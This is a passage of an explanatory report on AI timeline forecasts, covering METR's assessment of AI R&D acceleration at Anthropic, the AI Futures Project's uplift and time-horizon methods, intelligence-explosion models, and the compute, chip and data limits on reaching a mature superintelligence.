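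No score on this scale marks the point at which AI could replace a programmer. To use the scale in a forecast, the AI Futures Project ties scores to "effective compute", the computing power used in training, adjusted upwards for better software. In its model, each tenfold increase in training compute adds the same number of points. The group admits that a single number for training compute is becoming a doubtful guide to how capable an AI system is.

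The scores of released models show little sign of further acceleration in 2026, apart from a possible jump at Mythos Preview. The evidence for further acceleration comes from inside Anthropic, whose own version of the index includes unreleased models. The company let METR examine its data from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and interview about 15 employees. METR published the resulting *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November.

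METR estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It guessed that AI's help with the research accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

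The size of the acceleration is uncertain. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4x when METR includes other companies' models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the earlier period may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. The index also favours tasks that are easy to verify. TheZvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* notes that the acceleration is clear only if one counts the unreleased models, which outsiders can't test.

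Readers can't check much of METR's reasoning either, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that publishing the causes of the speed-up could show other companies how to go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. METR's figure is better evidence than a company's own announcement because METR reached its conclusions independently. But it covers only one company, and the low end of its range implies hardly any acceleration.

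### From the trend to a date for automated coding

The AI Futures Project used to predict when the automated coder would arrive from time horizons alone. In August 2026, its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* added two more methods. One extrapolates how much AI speeds up programmers, and the other extrapolates AI companies' revenue.

One method extrapolates AI's time horizon, the length of task it can complete, measured in human working time. The forecaster chooses a horizon long enough for an automated coder and estimates when the trend will reach it. In April 2026, Kokotajlo lowered his requirement from three years of human work to one, at an 80% success rate, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. A working year is about 2,000 hours, so Mythos Preview's horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes would have to double 9.3 times. That would take until about spring 2029 at Kokotajlo's estimate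 of four months per doubling, until summer 2028 at 89 days, or until autumn 2031 at seven months. The three-year requirement would add about six months to the spring 2029 date.

This calculation assumes that every doubling takes equally long. The AI Futures Project expects later doublings to come faster, even without AI helping with the research. It reasons that AI will eventually outperform people on tasks of every length, which would make its horizon infinite, and that doubling at a steady rate never reaches infinity. METR tested such a curve on models released up to March 2025 and found that a plain exponential fitted much better. That doesn't refute the argument, which is about what happens near the end of the trend. But the AI Futures Project concedes that people disagree strongly about whether doublings will speed up, that this choice can change the predicted date vastly, and that perhaps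 no finite horizon corresponds to an automated coder. It now prefers to extrapolate coding uplift.

**Coding uplift** is the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. An uplift of 1x means no speedup, so the group subtracts 1 and assumes that the extra speed doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo's central estimates in August 2026 were a current uplift of 2x, a doubling time of 5 months, and an uplift of 20x for the automated coder. Growing the extra speed from 1 to 19 takes log₂ 19 ≈ 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in about May 2028.

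The table repeats the calculation with other inputs, always from mid-August 2026.

| Uplift now | Doubling time | Uplift needed | Doublings | Months | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 5 months | 20x | 4.25 | 21 | May 2028 |
| 4x | 5 months | 20x | 2.7 | 13 | September 2027 |
| 1.2x | 5 months | 20x | 6.6 | 33 | May 2029 |
| 1.04x | 5 months | 20x | 8.9 | 44 | Spring 2030 |
| 2x | 3.5 months | 20x | 4.25 | 15 | November 2027 |
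| 2x | 10 months | 20x | 4.25 | 42 | February 2030 |
| 2x | 5 months | 32x | 5.0 | 25 | September 2028 |
| 1.2x | 10 months | 20x | 6.6 | 66 | Early 2032 |

An error in the estimate of today's uplift has little effect on the forecast date. If the true figure is 1.2x, the extra speed is a fifth of Kokotajlo's estimate, but the date moves by only a year. An error in the doubling time matters more, because the whole period lengthens in proportion to the doubling time. The date moves well past 2030 only if both estimates are too optimistic.

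The AI Futures Project also fits a curve relating the leading AI company's revenue to its models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). So far, revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 ECI points. The forecaster then guesses how much a company would earn when it first has an automated coder. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that automating the whole economy would be worth something like $40 trillion a year, and that AGI would arrive at revenues well below that.

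"Well below" is imprecise. The group expects revenue to multiply by 5 to 7 each year. At a factor of 6, a threshold that is ten times too low makes the date about 15 months too early. Revenue can also rise without any change in what a company's AI can do, because the company has more chips for serving customers or earns a better margin on them. But revenue reflects whether customers think AI is worth paying for, rather than a benchmark's choice of tasks.

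### Do programmers know how much AI helps them?

Coding uplift is more relevant to forecasts than a benchmark score, but nobody has measured it well. Kokotajlo's estimate of 2x is a compromise between several sources. A METR study found an uplift of 1.04x to 1.2x, though METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, privately estimated 1.7x for AI research work as a whole. The average answer in an internal Anthropic survey in April 2026 was 4x.

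Anthropic's surveys also supply most of the evidence for the doubling time. Reported uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, so the extra speed rose from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. The AI Futures Project lengthened this to about 3.5 months because Mythos Preview was ahead of Anthropic's usual trend, and Kokotajlo chose 5 months in deference to colleagues who thought growth was slower. But the two surveys aren't really comparable, because the 1.25x was a median among 30 of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool and the 4x was a geometric mean from a later survey.

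METR has objected to such surveys more than once. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that its staff survey provided little evidence about risk, because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and METR's previous research had shown that well-calibrated answers of this kind are hard to get. By October, users of Anthropic's best internal model were reporting in informal Slack polls that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. If that were literally true of coding, the 20x threshold would be less than one doubling away. METR called the polls very weak evidence, partly because people had put little effort into their answers.

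The AI Futures Project grants that staff probably exaggerate their extra speed but replies that a constant exaggeration doesn't affect the growth rate. If people always report twice the true extra speed, the reported figure still doubles as often as the true one. This is a fair reply about the doubling time, unless people started exaggerating more as the tools got better. Comparing two different samples can't rule that out.

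A company's code figures are also inconclusive. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. But Redwood Research guessed that even a 90% share would make engineers less than twice as fast, because AI makes it easy to produce code of very low value. Readers of an analysis by Kwa, a METR researcher, worked out that if engineers spend half their time on work other than coding, and all of that work remains necessary, even instant coding can only double their output. A company whose code output has much more than doubled is probably writing a lot of code that it would not have bothered with before.

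A reader of the August update raised a deeper objection to using uplift. AI might make an engineer 20 times faster and still produce nothing usable on its own. The engineer's share of the job would then take at most a twentieth of the time the whole job used to take, but a company couldn't dismiss its engineers while that share was essential. The group avoids this problem in its full model by assuming that AI will eventually do every coding task better than people. That assumption is reasonable in the long run, but it leaves open how long the last few tasks will take, and those could easily be the hardest.

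### From coding to research

In the AI Futures Project's model, the next step after coding is automated depends on how good AI's research taste is by then and how fast it improves. Automated coding helps only up to a point, because the company eventually has more ideas ready to test than its computers can handle.

AI systems have improved quickly at some of the skills used in AI research. CORE-Bench gives an AI the code and data behind a published paper and asks it to reproduce the results. According to Anthropic, AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had mastered the benchmark fifteen months later. Reproducing a result doesn't require deciding what is worth studying, but early results from P-Zero Research, which the AI Futures Project cited in August, come closer to measuring that ability. In those results, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans in research taste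 on tasks whose answers can be verified.

Dwarkesh Patel, whose argument appears in Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, thinks AI research resembles the kind of mathematics at which AI suddenly became excellent. He says both offer many easy gains to anyone persistent enough to try everything. But a failed experiment in AI research can use a great deal of computing time, while a failed line of proof uses very little.

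AI companies have started to publish figures on how much of their research AI does. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Claude does this work under human supervision, and Anthropic used its own models to rate how automated each piece of work was. These ratings could be wrong, and nobody outside the company can check them.

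Also in September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that a person had to step in during more than half of the 4-to-8-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully. OpenAI aims to have a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. Google has been vaguer. *2027*, a newsletter post by The Random Archivist, quotes Google's chief executive telling investors in October that AI was already speeding up the training and release of models.

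METR's interviews at Anthropic fit these descriptions. Staff said that most research progress there comes from people working with AI and only a little from AI working alone, though METR saw signs that this would soon change. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research by July.

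The November assessment changed the AI Futures Project's forecast considerably. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the group took METR's figures to mean that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast, since 80% of the extra 0.9 in METR's 1.9x is about 0.7. Three months earlier, the group's most aggressive model run had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026. The group also stressed that speeding up overall progress by 1.7x is a much bigger effect than making each employee 1.7 times as productive, because faster employees still have to wait for experiments to run.

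The group then estimated in several ways when the Superhuman AI Researcher, an AI that can take over all of AI research, would arrive. Extending the recent growth of research taste in a straight line gave July or September 2027. Extending Anthropic's automation levels gave late 2027, and extending its employees' reports of their own speed-up gave mid-2028. The full model, restricted to runs that matched METR's 1.7x, gave February 2027. The date moved later when the group also required the runs to match a speed-up of 1.2x in May, because growth from May to November was slower than in most runs.

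These are very early dates to draw from one company's redacted data. The authors published quickly, warned of possible modelling errors, and hadn't worked out why their August model had been so far off. thezvi, who also expects fast progress, put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and worried that some people were overreacting. He also thought anyone shocked by METR's report should have paid more attention to what the companies had been saying for months.

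### Results on real research tasks

The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam thinks the forecasters' measures exaggerate what AI can do in a real laboratory. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, from September 2026, he read OpenAI's results on its own research tasks as flat during the year. By November he had newer figures. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he found that the length of the internal tasks OpenAI's AI completes 80% of the time had grown between June and October, but far more slowly than METR's trend or the *AI 2027* scenario would predict. He argues that the gap is widening.

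Redwood Research finds a smaller gap. It estimates that horizons on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies are two or three times shorter than on METR's tasks, and it doesn't see the gap growing rapidly. If the gap stays that size and horizons double every four months, real work lags the benchmark by only four to six months. If Naam is right that the gap keeps growing, horizons on real work double more slowly than on METR's tasks, and a date calculated from METR's doubling time could be years too early.

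A few months of data from one company can't show which of them is right. Staff may give the AI harder work as it improves, which would hold down its success rate. The two also rely on different companies. Naam uses data from OpenAI and Google and hardly any from Anthropic, which has not published comparable detail, whereas METR's evidence of acceleration comes only from Anthropic. Both could be right if one company is further ahead than the others or has organised its research to make better use of AI.

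### How much the agreement between methods is worth

In August the AI Futures Project's three methods for forecasting the arrival of an automated coder gave similar dates. Kokotajlo had guessed the inputs without working out what they implied, so the agreement struck him and made him somewhat more confident. The group acknowledged that its members might have subconsciously favoured inputs that confirmed their existing views. Lifland had seen the results of the simple uplift calculation before settling his own uplift inputs.

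Even honest guesses would not have been independent, because the same few people chose the thresholds for all three methods and used the same model of future computing power and software progress to turn each threshold into a date. The measures also move together, since a better coding model raises its time horizon, its users' speed and its maker's revenue. Agreement between the methods makes an error in any one of them less likely, but it is little evidence against errors they all share. METR's figures in November surprised the group despite this agreement.

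All of the methods also rely on continued growth in computing power, research staff and data. METR saw no evidence of a major obstacle at Anthropic over the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in this conclusion and had changed its view of the possible obstacles several times. Kokotajlo's uplift calculation needs that growth to last until about May 2028. With an uplift of 1.2x today and a ten-month doubling time, the growth would have to last until 2032, which leaves much more time for shortages of chips, electricity or data to slow progress.

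## How long would it take to get from automated research to a mature superintelligence?

Published models mostly give a few months to a few years to get from automated AI research to the first superintelligence, with a real chance that it takes much longer. They don't cover the further step to a mature superintelligence, which also needs chips, machines and tests in the physical world. Better software can speed these up but not replace them.

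### How the feedback loop works

As AI improves, it does more of the research, but the easy discoveries run out, so each further improvement takes more work. Progress speeds up if the AI workforce grows faster than the difficulty, and slows down if it doesn't.

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) uses a toy example to show how automated research could either speed up or slow down. An AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the efficiency of AI, so after two months the same chips can run two AI researchers. Suppose the next doubling takes six papers, which two researchers write in three months. If the one after that takes 18 papers, four researchers need four and a half months, so progress is slowing even though the workforce keeps doubling. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, two researchers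 finish it in a month and a half, and progress is accelerating.

Eth and Davidson describe the balance with a number, *r*, which is how many times software doubles each time the total research effort to date doubles. "Software" means everything besides hardware that makes AI better, including algorithms, training data and the tools around a model. Software doubles when it improves enough to help research as much as running twice as many copies of the AI would.

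Each doubling of software requires the total effort to date to grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*), so it takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much work as the doubling before. Twice as many AI researchers do that work, so it takes 2^(1/*r*) / 2 = 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long. If *r* is above 1, each doubling is quicker than the last.

This assumes that twice as many researchers do twice as much, which is optimistic because they duplicate each other's work and share the same chips for experiments. Davidson and Houlden (2025) allow for this in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* with a second number, *p*. At their middle estimate of 0.3, doubling the number of researchers multiplies the pace of progress by 2^0.3, an increase of about 23%. Each doubling of software then takes 2^(*p*(1/*r* − 1)) times as long as the last.

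The table shows how long it would take for software to become about a thousand times better, which is ten doublings. The times are only illustrative, because the four months for the first doubling is a made-up figure and *r* is held constant.

| *r* | Ten doublings, simplest model | Ten doublings, *p* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | About 18 years | About 5 years |
| 1 | 40 months | 40 months |
| 1.5 | About 17 months | About 30 months |
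| 3 | About 11 months | About 23 months |

In the simplest model, lowering *r* from 1.5 to 0.7 lengthens the time from 17 months to 18 years. With *p* at 0.3, the gap is much smaller because explosions build up and fizzles die away more slowly. The time also depends on the length of the first doubling. Eth and Davidson use one month in their examples, which would divide every figure in the table by four.

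Progress can also be fast before it fizzles out. Eth and Davidson find that if *r* is 0.7 and the first doubling takes one month, software would improve about 30-fold in a bit under a year. They think AI now gains roughly this much in a year from software and hardware combined, but the 30-fold improvement would start from AI that could already do all AI research.

### What is known about r

The best data come from image recognition. Epoch AI compared growth in training efficiency with growth in the number of researchers, and its median estimate of *r* was 1.4 (90% range: 0.8 to 2.4). Its central estimates for other kinds of software ranged from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. Eth and Davidson used these and other figures to make a best guess of about 1 to 4 for AI software as a whole.

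Five months later, Davidson and Houlden started from the same 1.4 and ended at 1.2. They first doubled the figure, because more efficient training also makes more capable models possible, and then raised it to 4 to include improvements made after the main training run. They lowered it to 3 because the supply of chips would no longer be growing, to 1.7 because researchers would no longer have new sizes of hardware on which to find easy gains, and to 1.2 because returns in most fields get worse over time.

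The estimated range for *r* is 0.4 to 3.6, with about a 60% chance that it is above 1 when AI takes over the research. The upward and downward adjustments were each roughly threefold, and several were guesses. Slightly different guesses would have put the middle estimate below 1, so we can't tell from the data whether progress would accelerate or slow down.

### How fast and how far

Davidson and Houlden's simulation starts when AI can replace each human researcher at a company with 30 equally capable AIs that think 30 times as fast. That is 900 times as much thinking, but they expect software to improve only 2 to 32 times as fast as it did in 2020–2024, with a median of 8. The company's supply of chips stays fixed throughout the simulation.

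Davidson and Houlden also need an upper limit on software progress, because better software can only get so much out of a given computer. They use the human brain for comparison, estimating that it performs about 10^15 operations a second, or 10^24 over 30 years of learning (about 10^9 seconds). If the first AI to automate AI research takes 10^28 operations to train, it needs ten thousand times as much computation as a person does to learn the job. People don't learn as efficiently as possible either, since they sleep, forget and spend time on other subjects. They put the total room for improvement at between 6 and 16 factors of ten, and in their model *r* falls steadily to zero as software approaches the limit.

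| AI progress, at the recent rate | Chance that it fits into one year | Chance that it fits into four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | About 60% | About 40% |
| At least 10 years' worth | About 20% | About 10% |

Superintelligence lies about ten years of progress beyond the simulation's starting point, according to a very rough estimate in one of the paper's footnotes. For comparison, three years of progress separated GPT-2 from the first ChatGPT. If the estimate is right, the model implies only about a 20% chance that superintelligence follows within a year of automated research. The true chance should be higher if companies keep adding chips, because Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent progress to computing power.

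The same paper calls its model a back-of-the-envelope calculation. The model probably overstates the explosion, because weaker AI will have found many of the easy improvements before AI can do all the research. A variant that allowed for this gave similar results. Other researchers expect the explosion to end much sooner. Davidson and Houlden cite Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, who doubt that it would improve algorithms more than tenfold.

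The AI Futures Project first used a different method. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), written for *AI 2027*, estimated how long human researchers would need for each step without AI help or new chips, and then how much faster AI would make the work.

| Step | Humans alone (median) | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| From superhuman coder to Superhuman AI Researcher | 4 years | 4 months |
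| To an AI vastly better than the best human researchers | 19 years | 4 months |
| To superintelligence | 95 years | 5 months |

In this forecast, research that would take humans more than a century takes a median of about 13 months, because AI speeds it up 5-fold at the start and 2,000-fold at the end. But the forecast is very uncertain. The 80% interval for how long humans alone would need for the last step runs from 2.4 years to a million years. If the superhuman coder arrived in March 2027, the 80% interval for the arrival of superintelligence would run from June 2027 to beyond 2100.

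The AI Futures Project replaced this forecast in December 2025 with a new model, which produced the takeoff times of one to two years given earlier. That model assumed that a better algorithm improves AI immediately, but in practice a company has to train a new AI system with the algorithm before it gains anything. In August 2026 the group revised the model to simulate the leading AI system's training run, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely and the typical takeoff somewhat slower.

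Its forecasters then adjusted the results by hand, partly in the other direction. Lifland shortened his takeoff because AI would also speed up chip design, chip production and the wider economy, effects the model leaves out. For a similar reason, Halstead capped the time from the automated coder to TED-AI at two, five or ten years in three-quarters of his simulations. He also set a minimum of six months in a quarter of his simulations, in case research has steps that must happen in sequence and that the model misses.

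### Would experiments hold AI researchers back?

The main objection to a fast takeoff is that AI research is experimental. A company tests an idea by training a model with it, usually a small one, and that takes chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its research compute in 2024 on experiments and 10% on final training runs. If a company suddenly has 900 times as much thinking but no more chips, its researchers will spend much of their time waiting for results.

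Nearly everyone who models takeoff agrees that the need to run experiments would limit how much automated coding speeds up AI research. Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that a superhuman coder would make the coding in AI research about 100 times faster, but they expected overall progress to be only 5 times faster. Modelers disagree about whether experiments would only slow an intelligence explosion or stop it.

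The time from automated research to a mature superintelligence depends on how well extra thought can replace extra experiments. Davidson and Houlden model progress as a power of thinking multiplied by a power of compute, with equal weight on each. Making each researcher 30 times faster then multiplies progress by 30^0.5, or about 5.5. Having 30 times as many researchers multiplies it by only about 2.8, because they get in each other's way. Together, the two changes multiply progress by about 15. In this formula, more thinking always helps, even when chips are scarce. If thinking can't replace experiments, the gains soon stop, just as hiring more cooks doesn't produce more bread once the oven is full.

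Economists have tried to test which picture is more accurate. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used changes in the relative price of researchers and compute to estimate how easily AI companies can substitute one for the other. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. They suggest that companies give randomly chosen teams more staff or more chips and compare the results. A cheaper option would be to ask managers how much faster they would work with twice as many staff or twice as many chips.

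A few AI researchers interviewed for *AI 2027* thought they would progress about 40% more slowly with a tenth of their compute, which suggests that compute is a fairly mild bottleneck. But they were imagining an ordinary team with fewer chips, and their estimate may not apply to a company with 900 times as much thinking per chip.

Eth and Davidson answer this objection by arguing that better software reduces the computing power each experiment needs. If an improved algorithm could train a model the size of GPT-3 on a laptop, every researcher with a laptop could run experiments of that size. But they acknowledge that experiments may also need to get larger to be useful. Tests on a small model may reveal little about a model many generations ahead of it.

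There is some evidence for that weakness. Cunningham and colleagues cite research by Hans Gundlach and others, which found that algorithms for the main training stage improved about 2.5-fold a year for frontier models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. Many discoveries apparently help only when there is a lot of computing power. In the extreme case, AI would stop improving soon after the supply of chips stopped growing, no matter how good the algorithms were. Cunningham and colleagues offer a less gloomy explanation. Researchers expected to have ever more chips, so they looked for algorithms that suit large models. With a fixed supply, they might look for different ones and find them.

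### How short can a cycle get?

Training runs add a delay that more researchers can't remove. A company whose training runs last three months can't produce a new generation of AI every two weeks. It could use part of each software improvement to shorten the next training run instead of making the model better, but the explosion would build more slowly. When Davidson and Houlden tested a version of their model in which training time halves whenever the pace of progress doubles, the probabilities in their table changed by no more than two percentage points. The AI Futures Project found a clearer slowdown, but a fast takeoff was still possible.

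*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) analyses the same delay mathematically. In the usual equations, if *r* is above 1, AI's ability rises to infinity by a fixed date. Nobody expects that literally, but the equations do imply that most of the progress comes shortly before that date. The paper shows that ability can rise this way only if the time for one turn of the loop also shrinks rapidly towards zero. If a turn can never take less than a month, there are at most twelve turns in a year. Each turn could still bring a bigger improvement than the last, so progress could be faster than exponential, but ability would never reach infinity. The paper predicts that a period of explosive growth would end when developers can't shorten the cycle any further.

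A minimum time between generations of AI would matter for institutions even if it changed the date of superintelligence very little, because a government could do things in a month that it couldn't do in an hour.

### Is the loop already strong enough?

*r* describes what happens once AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues studied the current loop, in which people still do much of the work. They asked whether AI progress would keep speeding up if the numbers of staff and chips stopped growing, which they call "self-sustaining acceleration".

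The Epoch Capabilities Index measures the ability of AI models. Raising a model's score by one point takes AI algorithms that are about 15% more efficient. In recent years algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so 15% more efficiency has taken about 15% more effort. If a model that scores one point higher also raises a company's research effort by more than 15%, the company reaches the next point sooner, and progress accelerates by itself.

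To see how far AI is from this threshold, they compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assumed that the older model gave engineers no speedup and that the newer one gave them the fourfold speedup Anthropic's staff reported for Mythos Preview. That works out to 9% a point. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and the true return was probably lower still because engineers' time is only one part of research effort. To reach 15% a point, staff would have had to become roughly ten times as productive.

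The threshold is at least as uncertain as the 9%. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithms become 3 times as efficient each year, but they also list an estimate of 10 times for all software improvements combined. Using that estimate and keeping their other inputs the same would lower the threshold to about 7%, below the 9%. But research effort may now be growing much faster than they assumed, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute devoted to internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

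The authors also expect the return to be rising, because recent models help researchers far more than early ones did. An average over 16 points does not show that trend. In a July note for METR (2026), two of them described the calibration as "very loose" and said they could not rule out a rapid and extended acceleration.

METR found in November that progress at Anthropic had sped up, but Anthropic was still adding staff and chips, so the finding doesn't settle whether AI self-improvement has become self-sustaining. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes self-improvement with a "reproduction number", similar to the one for an infectious disease. When the number is above 1, each improvement leads to larger ones in later generations of AI. Money and chips can drive fast progress while the number is below 1, and the number can pass 1 before anyone notices an acceleration.

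Even a real explosion could be narrow. Cunningham and colleagues think it would most likely begin with tasks whose results a computer can check, such as optimising programs and some kinds of mathematics. AI could become superhuman at those while remaining mediocre at work where success is harder to define.

Rapid progress could also be brief if AI can improve only some parts of its own development. Suppose that two parts of training each use half of the computation, and AI reduces one of them to almost nothing. The total falls by almost half, and then progress stops until someone improves the other part. The early gains would look like the start of an intelligence explosion, and a forecaster who extrapolated from them would expect superintelligence too soon.

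### From the first to a mature superintelligence

Suppose the takeoff succeeds and one company has a superintelligence in its data centres. Scaling it up, making it reliable and enabling it to act widely in the physical economy could take very different lengths of time.

Scale may be the quickest to achieve, because software improvements that make AI smarter also make it cheaper to run. Using an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt, Davidson and Houlden work out that six years' worth of progress, without any new chips, would take a company from 30,000 AI researchers at the level of top human experts to 30 million superintelligent ones. Each would think 120 times as fast as a person, up from 30 times. That is a large workforce for one company, but it would not be enough to run much of the world's industry if every machine and office needed its own AI.

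Reliability is harder to judge. If progress were ten times as fast as now, the estimated lag of about two and a half years between the 50% and 99% time horizons would shrink to about three months. But people would still have to check whether the AI had become reliable. To be 95% confident that it fails less than once in a thousand tries, testers need about 3,000 successes in a row. They could run that many tests in an afternoon for short programs with a known right answer, but they could not build 3,000 power stations to see whether the designs were safe. For problems that no human expert can solve, they might not be able to tell whether an answer was right.

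Some of the evidence must also come from physical experiments. A superintelligence could choose better experiments, run many of them at once and replace others with simulations. But it could not learn the five-year side effects of a new drug in a month by giving the drug to more patients. When a process is slow, extra intelligence helps mainly by reducing the number of attempts needed.

AI's ability to act widely in the physical economy depends on two further feedback loops, both slower than the one in software. In one, AI designs better chips, and the better chips run more AI. Research on chips has had higher returns than research on software. Eth and Davidson report that, over the industry's history, each doubling of total research spending has halved the cost of computing about seven times. They report about five halvings for AI chips, and think both figures may be somewhat too high. By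 that measure, *r* for hardware is well above 1.

The chip loop is slow because new chips have to be manufactured, and much better ones may need new machines or a new factory, whereas a company can use a new algorithm in its next training run. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year. If that rate held, a superintelligence that appeared at the end of 2029 would have about 3.3 times as much computing power to draw on by the end of 2030. That growth is fast compared with other industries, but very small compared with the thousandfold gains that software might bring.

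The other loop is industrial. AI helps build factories, power stations and robots, which are used to make more chips and robots, and the new robots build more factories. The financial part of this loop already exists, because better AI earns its maker more money, which buys more chips. The physical part would start from a small base. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that there are a million useful robots when superintelligence arrives and that it needs a billion to act widely in the economy. The number of robots would have to double about ten times, which would take 20 months if each doubling took two months, or a decade if each took a year.

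People could do much of the physical work in the meantime. The world already has factories, laboratories and billions of skilled workers, and a superintelligence could tell those workers what to do if their employers adopted it quickly enough. It could therefore begin to act widely in the economy well before the robots were ready, though only at human speed and with existing machines.

Superintelligence could therefore mature about a year after it first appears if development relied on existing factories, human workers and tasks that are quick to test. It would more likely take several years if development had to wait for new chip factories, a large robot workforce or slow experiments. This range is a judgement, because the takeoff models don't cover this period.

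### What would have to happen for 2030 to be the date of maturity

For a mature superintelligence to arrive by the end of 2030, research must be automated early enough to leave time for takeoff and maturing. The table shows the latest possible date for several invented combinations of those two times.

| From automated research to first superintelligence | From first to mature | Latest date for automated research |
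|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1 year | Mid-2029 |
| 1 year | 1 year | End of 2028 |
| 1 year | 2 years | End of 2027 |
| 2 years | 2 years | End of 2026 |
| 2 years | 3 years | End of 2025 (already past) |

Kokotajlo's July median for fully automated AI research is the end of 2028. That leaves one year for the takeoff and one for maturing before the end of 2030, so both would have to go quickly. If the Superhuman AI Researcher arrives in mid-2027, as one of the AI Futures Project's November extrapolations implies, the two steps could take three and a half years together. That is enough time for a takeoff that the group would consider ordinary in length and some new industrial construction, but probably not for several generations of chip factories.

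If automated research arrives only in 2029 or 2030, a first superintelligence by the end of 2030 is still possible, but a mature one is very unlikely. The takeoff would have to last only months, and the superintelligence would have to mature almost entirely with machines that already existed.

The physical work would also have to begin before the superintelligence existed. Most of the data centres, power stations and robot factories in use in 2030 will have been planned by 2028 or 2029. If superintelligence arrived at the end of 2029, human managers and weaker AI would have had to order them before anyone knew whether the takeoff would succeed.

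## What could push the date well past 2030?

A slowdown in AI progress causes a longer delay when there is more progress left to make. If a chip shortage, for example, halved the recent speed of progress from now on, a forecast that AI research will be fully automated in two years would slip by two years, and a ten-year forecast would slip by ten.

### Money, chips, power and data

Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, it would grow nearly 120-fold in four years. Even if each dollar bought four times as much computing power by then, buyers would have to spend about 30 times as much a year, and they already spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI data centres. Growth this fast has to end at some point, and if it ends before AI can do AI research, superintelligence could arrive well after 2030.

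Toby Ord expects a noticeable slowdown from about 2027. In an interview published in August 2026, he said that one mistake people make about AI dates is to assume that inputs will keep growing at the same rate. Some of the early growth in computing power, he says, came from companies spending more and from moving existing chip production over to AI. Once that production has moved, the industry has to build new factories, which takes years. AI chips also need fast memory, which only three companies make in quantity, and data centres need a power supply, which can take longer to arrange than the building takes to construct. Training text is also limited, because another year of books and scientific papers adds little to what people have already written.

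Even steady growth in computing power reduces a language model's error slowly. In an earlier interview with 80,000 Hours, Ord said that halving the remaining error takes about a million times as much computing power. This means the error is proportional to *C*^−0.05, where *C* is the computing power, so a tenfold increase removes only about 11% of it. If computing power grows 3.3-fold a year, a millionfold increase takes eleven and a half years. If better algorithms also triple what each chip can achieve every year, the same halving takes about six. But this error measures how badly a model predicts text, and a small drop in it can make a model much more useful. AI companies have already achieved one such halving, and the later models could do far more than the earlier ones.

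Companies now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem and gets a reward if it succeeds. Ord considers this inefficient because the model may write pages of reasoning and then get a single score, whereas in pretraining, the first stage of building a model, it gets feedback on every word it predicts. He estimates that ten times as much reinforcement learning improves a model only about as much as letting it think three times as long before it answers.

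Letting models think for longer also has limits. Looking back on 2025, 80,000 Hours reported that longer thinking accounted for more than two-thirds of the gains from "reasoning" models, and that companies couldn't repeat those gains without many more chips. This was a popular reason to expect slower progress in 2026, but it has since weakened. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, also from 80,000 Hours, includes a segment on why this effect "wasn't as big as believed".

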